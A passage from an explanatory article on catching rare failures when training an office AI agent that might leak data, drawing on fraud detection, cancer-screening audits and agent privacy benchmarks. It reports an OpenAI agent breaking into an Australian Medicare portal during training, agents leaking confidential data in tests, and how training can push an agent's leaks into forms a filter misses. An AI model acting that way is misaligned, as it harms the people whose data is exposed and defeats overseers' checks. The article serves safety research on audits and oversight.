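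The high automation rates thus depend on the assumption that nothing changes, and the data aren't enough to determine whether that is safe. Deng tried to estimate L from past audits, but they were too sparse to give a useful value. In a simulation where the risk was over the limit, a bank using the correct L wrongly allowed automation at most 4% of the time. This rose to as much as 61% with L at half its true value, and to nearly 100% with L at zero. Setting L 50% higher than necessary almost eliminated these errors, but the system then rarely approved anything that was safe.

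Deng had predicted in advance that the system would send everything to human review if risk could rise by 10% of the limit each month. On a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank-account applications, it still automated 99.2% of cases because the audits put risk so far below the limit. The same allowance for rising risk can therefore stop automation in one setting and make no difference in another.

The audit rate also involves a trade-off, because people have to check more cases when it is too low or too high. For online payments with a three-day delay before labels arrived, people had to check 27.0% of cases at an audit rate of 5%, because the system had too little evidence to approve more on its own. The share fell to 23.2% at an audit rate of 10%, then rose to 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%, as the audits took more time than the extra automation saved.

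The evidence for the office agent runs out much sooner. Even if the company assumes that nothing has changed since the audits, it needs about 60,000 clean audits to show that the agent at least breaks even. If it reserves half of its risk limit for possible change, it needs about 120,000.

### Fraudsters and policies adapt differently

Cardholders see their statements and want their money back, so they report fraud. But someone whose confidential file the office agent sent to a stranger may never hear about it. The card-fraud experiments depend on cardholders' reports, because they score each method against labels that eventually arrived. They therefore show much more about how to cope with late reports than about how to find frauds that nobody ever reports.

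Fraudsters also change their methods on purpose. A thief whose payment fails can try another shop the same day, and can respond to a new rule without having been caught by it. Customers' habits also change. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined payments from two different months to create a sudden change, the classifier trained on late labels lost 12.5% of its yield, while the separate classifiers lost 7.7%. Fresh labels from investigators helped the system adapt.

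The office agent's policy changes only when training updates it. If a filter catches leaks in attached files but misses them in pasted text, the reward can shift the agent's leaks from attachments to pasted text, even if the agent has no information about the filter. The record would then look much as it does when fraudsters switch to a method the bank can't detect.

Unlike a bank, the company can stop the adaptation by freezing a version of the agent, which it can then audit for as long as it likes. Deng's allowance then has to cover only changes in the tasks and the people who set them. The company can also rerun an old task with a new version to see what has changed. When it blocks a message, it can open the message and check whether the recipient was allowed to see the file, whereas a bank that refuses a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

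## What has medical screening learned about missed disease?

When a radiologist overlooks a tumour on a mammogram, the woman gets a normal result and has nothing to dispute, unlike a cardholder who sees a wrong payment. She usually has no further test until the next screening round, often two years later. Many missed tumours grow and cause symptoms, so screening programmes eventually find out about them, but estimating how many they never find out about is harder.

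### How missed cancers come to light

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Programmes use these cancers to estimate their sensitivity, which is the medical name for d, the share of existing cancers that screening catches.

sensitivity ≈ cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Lei, Falcaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* that this estimate can be wrong in either direction. Some interval cancers began after the screening, so the screening could not have missed them. The estimate also leaves out missed cancers that grow too slowly to cause symptoms before the next round. It is available only years after the mistakes it measures.

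Radiologists separate missed cancers from new ones by re-reading the old images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists in Norway re-read the mammograms of 46 interval cancers, knowing where each tumour had later appeared. They saw obvious signs in 17%, subtle signs in 22%, non-specific signs in 20% and nothing in 41%. Someone should therefore have caught 17% or 39% of these cancers, depending on whether subtle signs count.

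Reviewers can see a tumour more easily when they know where to look. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reduced this effect by mixing mammograms from Swiss interval cancer cases with 90 normal ones and not telling the reviewers where the cancers were. The reviewers would have investigated 37 of the 119 cancers in the final analysis, or 31%. An earlier review that Moshina and colleagues cite found shares from 4% to 40%.

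Many of the Swiss misses had drawn radiologists' attention at the original screening. They had met to discuss 23 of those 37 mammograms and had ordered further tests for 15 without finding cancer. The office agent's company may have similar cases, in which a filter raised an alert and a reviewer dismissed it. The company can easily recheck these because it already has a list of them.

A second reading can catch a miss before the patient goes home. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers more than 250,000 Danish mammograms, the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers, and two readers with a third to settle disagreements caught 73.9%. If the two readers had missed cancers independently and at the same rate, both would have missed about 13%, but the full process missed 26%. Some of those cancers were probably invisible or didn't exist yet,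 and others were hard for anyone to see. Germany's programme also uses double reading and detected about 70% to 72% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A company that adds a second leak filter similar to its first should expect the filters' misses to overlap in the same way.

### When only the positives get the definitive test

A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious patch is cancer, but doctors don't perform biopsies on women whose mammograms look normal. If researchers calculate mammography's sensitivity only from women who had biopsies, they leave out most of the cancers it missed. This error, called verification bias, is a form of the selective-labels problem.

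If doctors give the definitive test to at least some people who tested negative, researchers can use a correction named after Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people:

| | Tested positive | Tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 500 | 9,500 |
| Had the definitive test | 500 | 950 |
| Had the disease, among those | 80 | 4 |

Among people who had the definitive test, the screening test caught 80 of 84 cases, for an apparent sensitivity of 95%. But only 950 of the 9,500 people who screened negative had the definitive test, and it found 4 cases among them. At that rate, there would be about 40 cases among all 9,500, so the corrected sensitivity is 80/(80 + 40), or 67%.

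Specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, comes out too low rather than too high. The definitive test confirmed 946 healthy people among the negatives and 420 among the positives, so the uncorrected specificity is 946/1,366, or 69%. Scaling up the negatives tenfold raises it to 9,460/9,880, or 96%.

The correction gives each verified negative a weight of 10, just as the company weights an audited episode by 1/q. The correction assumes that doctors chose the 950 without regard to anything else that predicts disease. If they picked people with worrying symptoms, 40 would be too high. Researchers can allow for this by applying the correction separately to people with and without symptoms, if someone recorded the symptoms.

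The result also depends on only four cases. A 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases runs from about 11 to 102, so the sensitivity could be between 44% and 88%. For the office agent, the true sensitivity of the company's checker is 5%. An audit of 2,000 random unflagged episodes would usually find no leaks, which would give a corrected estimate of 100%. If the audit found one leak, the estimate would drop to about 1%.

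### Readers miss more when cancers are rare

These methods rely on people to recognise disease when they look carefully, but how well people do this seems to depend on how often they find it. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the everyday work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. They gave the patients invented names and records and spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one radiologist, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case.

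In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of them cancers, in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20%, but the difference could be due to chance.

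The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have made the effect look smaller. But interruptions and time pressure in the clinic could have made it look larger. The six laboratory readers had also done only 41% of the clinic readings. The pattern was the same in that 41%, but the evidence is weaker because there were so few cases.

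A cleaner experiment would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with 1% cancers would need thousands of normal mammograms. The 30% figure is not the hospital's real miss rate, because a radiologist on the research team picked cases of varying difficulty, including some cancers that an earlier reader had already missed. With only 50 cancers, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, at about 19% to 44%.

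Laboratory experiments with other images support the finding. In one simulation of baggage screening, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Demanding stronger evidence is often sensible, because a faint shadow is less likely to be a tumour when tumours are rare. (The prior-shift correction makes the same adjustment to a filter's scores.) But this stricter standard becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

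An auditor of the office agent would see a real leak only once in 10,000 tasks. If the company tests auditors on a set in which half the cases are leaks, it will probably overestimate their skill, even if the test leaks are as hard to spot as real ones. It will then underestimate the leak rate.

Planting leaks in the auditors' ordinary work is better, but 50 planted leaks in 2,000 audits would still make leaks 250 times as common as they really are. To keep planted leaks to 1% of audits, the company would need to spread the 50 over 5,000 audits.

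### Planted cases can measure misses without reducing them

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant cases to measure their miss rates. Others hoped that planted cases would also reduce misses, by making cancers seem more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested this idea against double reading, with about the same total workload for the people who first examined the images.

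In the double-reading version, two people examined each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other version, one person examined each image and used the time saved to examine extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants knew about the extra images and got feedback on them. Reviewers then rechecked the ordinary images in which someone had reported a target.

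The participants were mostly students with no medical training. In one experiment they looked for a letter T on a noisy background, and in another for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours. With planted discs, they probably found more of the real targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Their ability to tell targets from the background, which psychologists measure as d′, was about the same as with double reading. Chen and Howe call this ability "sensitivity", although in medicine the word means the share of cases caught. The letter experiment gave weak evidence that d′ improved. Chen and Howe concluded that the method did not merit a trial in clinics.

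Results from students looking at discs are a limited guide to what radiologists would do. Chen and Howe also cite two earlier experiments in which bursts of common targets did improve d′, one with laboratory staff who read smears and one with airport screeners. But Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, describe a series of failed attempts to help people find rare targets, such as making them work in pairs or slow down. In one set of seven such experiments, only bursts of common targets with feedback raised the number found, and they also raised false alarms.

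A company should use planted cases differently depending on whether it wants to measure misses or reduce them. To measure how auditors normally perform, it should plant few cases, keep them secret and delay feedback, because making auditors more alert would change the performance it is trying to measure. To reduce misses by making auditors more alert, it should plant many cases and give feedback immediately. The catch rate on those cases would reflect how auditors perform when they expect to find leaks, and it would probably fall once the planting stopped.

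More false alarms may also be easier to accept in an audit than in a clinic. A false alarm in breast screening brings a healthy woman back for more tests. In 2,000 audits, a 20% false-alarm rate would give a second auditor about 400 episodes to recheck.

### Re-reading cervical smears

Cervical screening has long used audit sampling. A technician examines a smear, a sample of cells from the cervix, under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. US rules require laboratories to re-read at least 10% of the smears they report as negative.

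The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled the results of re-reading studies in *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*. Published miss rates ranged from under 1% to 93%, partly because researchers counted different things:

| Smears re-read | One way of counting | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| 19,474 at two university medical centres | 2.0% of negative smears were really abnormal | 30% of abnormal smears had been reported as negative |
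| 435 from high-risk patients at a university laboratory | 9.4% miss rate for definite lesions | 25.0% miss rate if doubtful cells count too |
| Negative smears at a state laboratory | 0.7% abnormal in a random sample | 13.6% abnormal in the five years before a diagnosis |

The two figures in the top row have different denominators. If re-readers found about 390 abnormal smears among the 19,474 negatives, and the laboratory had already found about 910 others, the laboratory missed 390 of 1,300, or 30%. The office agent's company could make its checker look excellent by dividing the missed leaks by all episodes with no recorded leak. That gives 19 of 199,999, or less than 0.01%, even though those 19 are 95% of all the leaks.

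As the bottom row of the table shows, smears from women who later turned out to have the disease are much more likely to contain a miss, so they can't replace a random sample.

Re-readers also miss abnormal smears, far more often than many laboratories assume. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009), most US laboratories that used re-reading reported sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies found around 80%. In one trial, re-readers caught only 30% of missed smears when doubtful cells counted as abnormal, and none of the missed smears with more serious changes.

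These figures roughly explain the gap. If a laboratory finds 80 of 100 abnormal smears and the re-readers catch 30% of the other 20, the laboratory learns of six misses. Its sensitivity then appears to be 80/86, or 93%, when it is actually 80%. If the re-readers catch none, it appears to be 100%.

Renshaw and colleagues prefer a quick look before the full reading because it lets them measure how much the quick look misses. In a Montreal laboratory, technicians gave each of 51,792 smears a quick look of about 45 to 90 seconds. Other technicians then read the smears fully without knowing the first result, and pathologists decided the cases either reader had flagged.

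Suppose the full reading finds 850 abnormal smears, and the quick look finds 340 of these and 60 others. The full reading appears to have missed 60 of 910, or 6.6%. But the quick look caught only 400 of the 910, so Renshaw and colleagues would multiply the miss rate by 910/400, which gives 15%. This equals 60/400, the share of the quick look's abnormal smears that the full reading missed. With this correction, the Montreal laboratory's sensitivity was 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next, and individual technicians' sensitivity ranged from 64% to 100%.

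The calculation assumes that the two readings miss smears independently. If both tend to overlook the same ones, the true miss rate is higher than 15%.

### A quick look at everything

Britain chose a different policy from the United States. *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) describes how British laboratories took a second look, of about 60 seconds, at every smear that seemed negative or inadequate. Experts recommended this over fully re-reading 10% of them because studies had found it at least as good at preventing misses. When the Welsh programme began in 1999, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England were already doing it. At least two laboratories mixed in smears known to be abnormal to test the re-readers.

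Re-reading a random 10% of negative smears catches, on average, at most 10% of the missed cases. If the re-readers spot only 30% of the missed cases in that sample, the policy catches 3% of the total. A quick look at every negative smear does better if it catches more than 3%.

The same is true for the office agent. A thorough audit of 1% of episodes would find about 0.2 of the 19 unnoticed leaks on average, while a quick look at every episode that caught 30% of them would find about six. The two would take the same total time if the quick look took one minute per episode and each of the 2,000 audits took 100 minutes. The audits would still be more useful for estimating the leak rate, because the company can't estimate the total from six detected leaks without knowing what share the quick look catches.

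Castanon notes that the quick second look may become obsolete in Wales. Since September 2018, the Welsh programme has first tested each sample for the virus that causes cervical cancer. This test protects women better than reading smears does. Laboratories can automate it, so it depends much less on whether a tired person notices a few odd cells.

### Indicators that flatter weak screeners

Screening programmes also want to know which clinics or laboratories miss too much disease. Lei and colleagues found 20 indicators for this in documents from European cervical and colorectal programmes and the international groups that advise them. No indicator was used everywhere, and several could mislead.

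One measure of screening performance counts disease found in the next round as a miss from the previous round. Suppose 100 women have a lesion and a clinic finds only 10 of them. In the next round, it finds 10% of the remaining 90, or nine. The clinic then appears to have caught 10 of 19, or 53%. If no new lesions develop, a clinic can't score below 50% on this measure, because it misses lesions at the same rate when it looks again. The company would have the same problem if it reran an unchanged leak filter on old episodes to look for misses.

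Another indicator compares the early lesions found at screening with the cancers that appear between rounds. In cervical screening, the lesions can outnumber those cancers by more than 100 to one, so every clinic scores close to 100%.

The most common indicator is the share of people screened who turn out to have disease. A poor clinic in a high-risk area can score higher on this than a good clinic in a low-risk area. Renshaw and colleagues tested a similar measure, the share of smears that each technician called abnormal. It tracked sensitivity closely (a correlation of 0.83) when the laboratory as a whole caught 85% of abnormal smears. The correlation disappeared among a group of technicians who together caught 95%, so the measure was useful only when there were many mistakes to detect.

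### The Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems because it compares two ways of screening in similar groups of people. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers.

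The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored below 10, and two read the 7% that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. The researchers let radiologists see the risk scores, partly to use the prevalence effect. They hoped radiologists would raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely.

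| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Unlike the planted discs, it therefore seems to have helped readers tell cancers from healthy tissue, instead of just making them report more. Radiologists still recalled only 39% of the women in the system's highest-risk category, although they had been told to recall all of them except obvious false alarms.

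The interval-cancer result is less conclusive. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the trial did show that. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore doesn't establish the "fewer missed cancer cases" that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced.

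The table can also be used to estimate how many missed cancers an interval-cancer count leaves out. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers total 420 in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 65. The double-reading group probably had many other cancers that screening missed and that had not caused symptoms within two years. If that group had about 420 cancers, double reading caught 62% of them, rather than the 74% calculated from the 355 known cancers.

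Showing readers a risk score could make a cancer easier to miss when the score is wrong, because a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who expects to find nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews smaller studies in which readers became much less accurate when an AI system missed a cancer or gave a wrong suggestion. In Norway, Moshina and colleagues ran a newer version of the MASAI software on their 46 interval cancers. It gave its highest score to seven of the eight cancers with obvious signs, but it gave a low score to 19 of the 46, and the reviewers couldn't see most of those 19 either.

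Other trials have found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by about 4% in one trial, and that AI support for a single reader raised it by 14% in another. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the trials addressed different questions.

### Finding disease that would have done no harm

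Some of the extra cancers found in MASAI may be cases of overdiagnosis, which means finding a real disease that would not have caused symptoms or death in the patient's lifetime. Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive because the cancer is there, so the woman may have surgery or other treatment she didn't need. Her doctors can't tell that the treatment was unnecessary, because they can't see what the tumour would have done without it.

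In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026) cite a British review that estimated a reduction in breast-cancer deaths of about 20% among women invited to screening and put overdiagnosis at 11% to 19%, depending on the method. They also give estimates for 1,000 women: screening saves eight lives and overdiagnoses four women, another 170 return for more images that reveal nothing dangerous, and 30 have a biopsy of something benign.

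In MASAI, the AI group had 23 more in situ cancers than the control group. These cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Among the most common type, each group had three low-grade cases, the grade most likely to be harmless, but the AI group had nine more intermediate-grade and 12 more high-grade cases. Bertolaccini and colleagues see the trial's results as a sign of real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. But as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

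Later screening rounds could help settle the question. If AI support merely found cancers earlier, the double-reading group should catch up as its remaining cancers grow. If the gap never closes, some of the extra cancers were probably harmless.

The office agent's company could make a similar mistake by telling its auditors to report anything that might be a leak. They would find more real leaks, but also trivial ones, such as a meeting time sent to a former colleague. If trivial leaks happen once in 1,000 tasks and each gets the full penalty of 20,000, the average penalty rises from 2 to 22 per task, and the agent learns to hand over work it could safely do. The company can avoid this more easily than a hospital, because an auditor can open the file and judge how much harm the leak could do.

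## How could the four methods be combined to train an agent that might leak data?

The office agent is imaginary, but real agents leaked data in tests in 2025 and 2026. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 125 simulated office tasks. Each task included four pieces of information the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. The models sent at least one sensitive piece in 16% to 51% of tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 28%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it left out almost half of what the recipients needed. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to consider who should see each piece, its leak rate fell to 22%, but the share of necessary information it passed on also fell, from 93% to 85%.

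In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran five agents on working email, chat and calendar software. The agents leaked data in 33% to 59% of 389 tasks, and an instruction to protect privacy lowered the average only from 46.8% to 43.0%. *AgentDAM* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, reports that a model can seem safer when asked about privacy than it is when it acts.

None of these figures estimates p, because every task contained something to withhold and nobody knows how often that is true in a real office. The figures also depend on other language models' judgments of what counted as a leak. The judge in Fu and colleagues' test agreed with people 83% to 91% of the time, and Wang and Zhang have not yet compared their judge's decisions with people's.

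### A breach that took weeks to find

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June 2026. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. It retrieved public and non-public data from the portal, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records.

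OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, and staff there read the email the next day. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI delayed because it wanted to give a full account, and that the company later said it should have shared its early findings.

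The agent took data it had no right to, while the office agent sends data to the wrong person, but both failures can leave the reward unchanged in the same way. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the Australian incidents happened during internal training and evaluation. A reward based on the agent's answer about medical spending would have reflected the break-in only if the grader noticed it.

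Searching for such failures after the fact is expensive. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching 50 petabytes of data for unintended activity. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

### Rewarding an agent for what it withholds

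Contextual integrity is the idea that information should flow only in ways that suit the situation. A patient's medical history can go to a doctor, but not to a hotel where the patient has booked a room. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) turns this idea into a reward. GPT-4 wrote about 700 cases, each with a task, some information that the task required and some that the model should withhold, and picked out keywords for both. The reward for an answer is

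R = share of required keywords present − share of restricted keywords present

or −1 if the answer breaks the required format. The results on 73 test cases were:

| Model | Withheld everything restricted, before → after | Included everything required, before → after | Did both, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9% → 75.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8% → 89.1% | 67.3% → 82.8% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
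| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6% → 78.1% | 67.2% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

The training also helped on PrivacyLens, a separate test with longer scenarios in which the model uses tools. The share of Qwen2.5-7B's helpful answers that leaked fell from 52% to 34%. Prompting the model to reason about contextual integrity, without training, lowered the share only to 46%.

Under this reward, the penalty for revealing all the restricted information equals the reward for completing the task perfectly, so C is effectively 1. The office agent's company would need to set C at 20,000.

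The checker also misses many leaks because it only looks for keywords in the final answer. If the keyword is "cancer", it accepts "she starts chemotherapy on Monday". It ignores the reasoning the model writes before its answer and any sensitive fact GPT-4 didn't list. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that norms about appropriate sharing don't cover a recipient who deliberately probes for secrets.

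### Leaks made of harmless pieces

Some secrets can be inferred only by combining several messages. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied research agents that read a company's private documents and search the web. If an agent makes two searches about a shop's traffic growth in 2020 and then one about something else that was 15%, an outsider who sees only the searches might guess that the shop's traffic grew by 15%.

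They trained a classifier to estimate the probability P that an outsider could infer something private from a set of searches. For each new batch of searches w, with W standing for the recent batches including w, the penalty is the larger of

direct = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

Suppose the latest batch scores 0.2 alone, the earlier batches score 0.4, and all of them together score 0.9. The direct penalty is zero, but the latest batch receives a mosaic penalty of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

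Gurung and colleagues used this penalty to train Qwen3-4B. The last two columns compare two judges on the same 100 tasks. StepFun-3.5-Flash supplied the labels for the classifier, while Opus 4.7 was not used in training.

| Training | Tasks solved | Tasks with a leak | Leaks according to StepFun, 100 tasks | Leaks according to Opus, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 34.0% | 38.3% | 52.0% |
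| Reward for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 49.7% | 75.7% |
| Reward for the task, with the leak penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 14.3% |

Training on the task alone made leaks more common, partly because the model searched more. The penalty removed most of them with little downside. But the StepFun judge found 74% as many leaks as the Opus judge before training and only 51% as many afterwards. This drop is consistent with training mainly removing the leaks StepFun could recognise, although the two judges may also differ in strictness.

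### What each method needs and misses

No reward for withholding information can be better than the checker behind it. The four remedies rely on different knowledge, so each can cover some of the others' blind spots:

| Method | What the company must know in advance | What it corrects | Does it give a failure rate? | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalty | C and d | C, and a low d on average | No | Nobody ever notices some kinds of leak, or nobody notices any leak during the run |
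| Importance weighting | How much more likely the steering makes each leak | A small p | Yes, if the steering can produce every kind of leak | The steering never produces one kind |
| Adversarial data | How to recognise a leak in a mock task | A small p, but only in training | No | The attacker repeats one trick, or the mock tasks look unlike real ones |
| Random audits | Each episode's chance of an audit | A low d, and C if auditors rate the harm | Yes | There are too few audits to find anything, or auditors don't recognise the leak |

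Audits find few leaks, but they are the only method that doesn't require knowing what leaks look like, so a sensible plan uses them to check the other methods.

### Dividing up 2,000 expert reviews

Suppose the company can afford 2,000 expert reviews, and the experts recognise every leak. As before, 2% of tasks are risky and cause 80% of the leaks, and steering makes each leak 100 times as likely. The company freezes the agent, so that every review describes the same version, and divides the reviews as follows:

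| Reviews | Number | Leak rate | Leaks found, on average | Leaks in 200,000 tasks that each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of risky tasks | 800 | 1 in 250 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Audits of other tasks | 200 | 1 in 49,000 | 0.004 | 980 |
| Steered episodes | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 2 |

The 800 audits cover a fifth of the 4,000 risky tasks, so each leak found in them represents five. The 1,000 steered episodes contain as many leaks as 100,000 ordinary ones, which is half the run, so each of those leaks represents two. The experts find about 13 leaks in all, compared with one in the ordinary record. If they recognise only 80% of leaks, they find about 11.

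The audits of risky tasks are enough to show, before any training, whether the agent should do those tasks on its own. If they find three leaks, the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate on those tasks runs from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 90. Even at 1 in 1,300, the expected harm to the company from leaks on each risky task would equal the value of about 15 completed tasks, so the agent shouldn't do these tasks on its own.

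### Checking the steering and seeding the adversary

The company can also use each leak found in an audit to test the steering, by rerunning the same task with the steered agent and seeing whether it makes the same kind of mistake. At 100 times the usual rate of 1 in 250, the steered agent should leak in about four of ten reruns. No expert has to check these reruns, because the company already knows which file to look for.

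If half of all leaks are pasted text and the steering again produces only attached files, the 800 audits would find 1.6 pasted leaks on average and have an 80% chance of exposing the gap. For a kind that makes up only a tenth of the leaks on risky tasks, the chance would be about 27%.

The same leaks give the adversary realistic material. If an audit finds that the agent pasted payroll figures into an email to the wrong one of two people with the same name, the adversary can build mock mailboxes that could lead to the same mistake, with different names, files and wording. A program checks whether the planted text leaked in these mock tasks, so they use no expert reviews. Like the keyword reward, the program misses a secret that the agent rewords.

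### Setting the penalty

C stays at 20,000, and the company doesn't need to divide it by d because the experts find leaks whether or not anyone had noticed them. The company multiplies C by the number of leaks each discovered leak represents, which gives 40,000 for a steered leak and 100,000 for a leak in an audited risky task, spread over the 200,000 tasks.

On risky tasks, steering and audits measure the same leaks, so adding the two penalties would count those leaks twice. The company should average them instead, giving more weight to the steered episodes because they contain more leaks. About eight of the ten steered leaks are on risky tasks. With the 3.2 from audits, that makes 11.2 finds for 16 actual leaks, so each find represents 1.43 leaks and gets a penalty of about 28,600. The other two steered leaks, on ordinary tasks, keep the full 40,000. The total is

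11.2 × 28,600 + 2 × 40,000 ≈ 400,000

or 2 per task, which is the true cost of the leaks. The ordinary reward should then stop deducting anything for leaks that someone happens to notice, since these estimates already include them. The company adds the penalty after any group normalisation.

By the earlier measure, the signal-to-noise ratio for the penalty can now reach about 3.6, compared with at most 1 for the recorded leaks.

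A leak found in one of the 200 audits of ordinary tasks would represent 980 leaks, and its penalty would be 19.6 million. The chance of finding one is only 0.4%, but a penalty of that size could ruin the update. It would be better to pause training and find out how the leak happened than to apply the penalty.

The mock tasks have no such weights, because nobody knows how often their situations occur in real use. The company has to experiment to decide how much they should influence training. It can increase their influence until the agent stops leaking in new mock tasks, and reduce it if the agent starts handing over ordinary work.

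### What 200 clean audits prove

The 200 audits of ordinary tasks will almost certainly find no leaks. By the rule of three, that result would put an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, on the leak rate for those tasks. The true rate is about 0.002%, but at 1.5% the expected harm from leaks on each task would equal the value of 300 completed tasks.

About 980 of the steered episodes are ordinary tasks at 100 times the usual leak rate, so for leaks that the steering can produce, they give as much evidence as 98,000 audits. For any other kind of leak, the company has only the 200 audits, and the limit is 1.5%.

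This gap could hide most of the expected loss. Suppose the agent also leaks once in 5,000 ordinary tasks in a way that the steering never produces. These leaks would add about 4 per task to the expected loss, twice as much as all the other leaks combined, yet the 200 audits have only a 4% chance of finding one. The audits are better at finding common problems, with an 87% chance of catching a kind of leak that affects 1 ordinary task in 100.

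### What no reward can fix at this budget

The reviewed episodes come from the agent as it was before training. Their weights are accurate only while the agent stays close to that version, so after the first updates, most of the training has to rely on mock tasks. The company then needs new audits to learn whether the agent has improved, but it has already used the 2,000 it had.

Another 800 audits would prove little. If none of them found a leak, they would show that the agent leaks on fewer than 1 in 270 risky tasks, but the rate before training was 1 in 250. To be worth more than a human on these tasks, the agent has to leak on fewer than 1 in 50,000, and showing that would take 150,000 audits with no leaks.

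More reviews wouldn't help with leaks that the experts can't recognise. An expert who reads one episode may not see that it reveals a secret when combined with five earlier ones. An expert also can't tell whether a recipient was allowed to see a file if the company never wrote that down. Such leaks keep a reward of 1 in both audits and steered episodes.

### Limiting access and requiring approval

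The company can also reduce p or C directly, without changing what the agent has learned. For example, Smalley and Greig report that after its agents' break-ins, OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gave agents stored copies of web pages instead.

A filter on outgoing messages lowers p. In Wang and Zhang's version, a second model lists the facts that the agent has read and decides whether to send each one, make it vaguer or withhold it. This cut the average leak rate from 46.8% to 17.8%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. If it reduced the office agent's leaks in the same proportion, each task would be worth about 0.24 instead of −1. But the second model failed to list 29.5% of the protected facts that the agent had read, so the filter couldn't protect those. The agents read 79% of all the protected facts without the filter and 74% with it. Removing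 access to files that a task doesn't need would protect them more reliably, because the agent could never read them.

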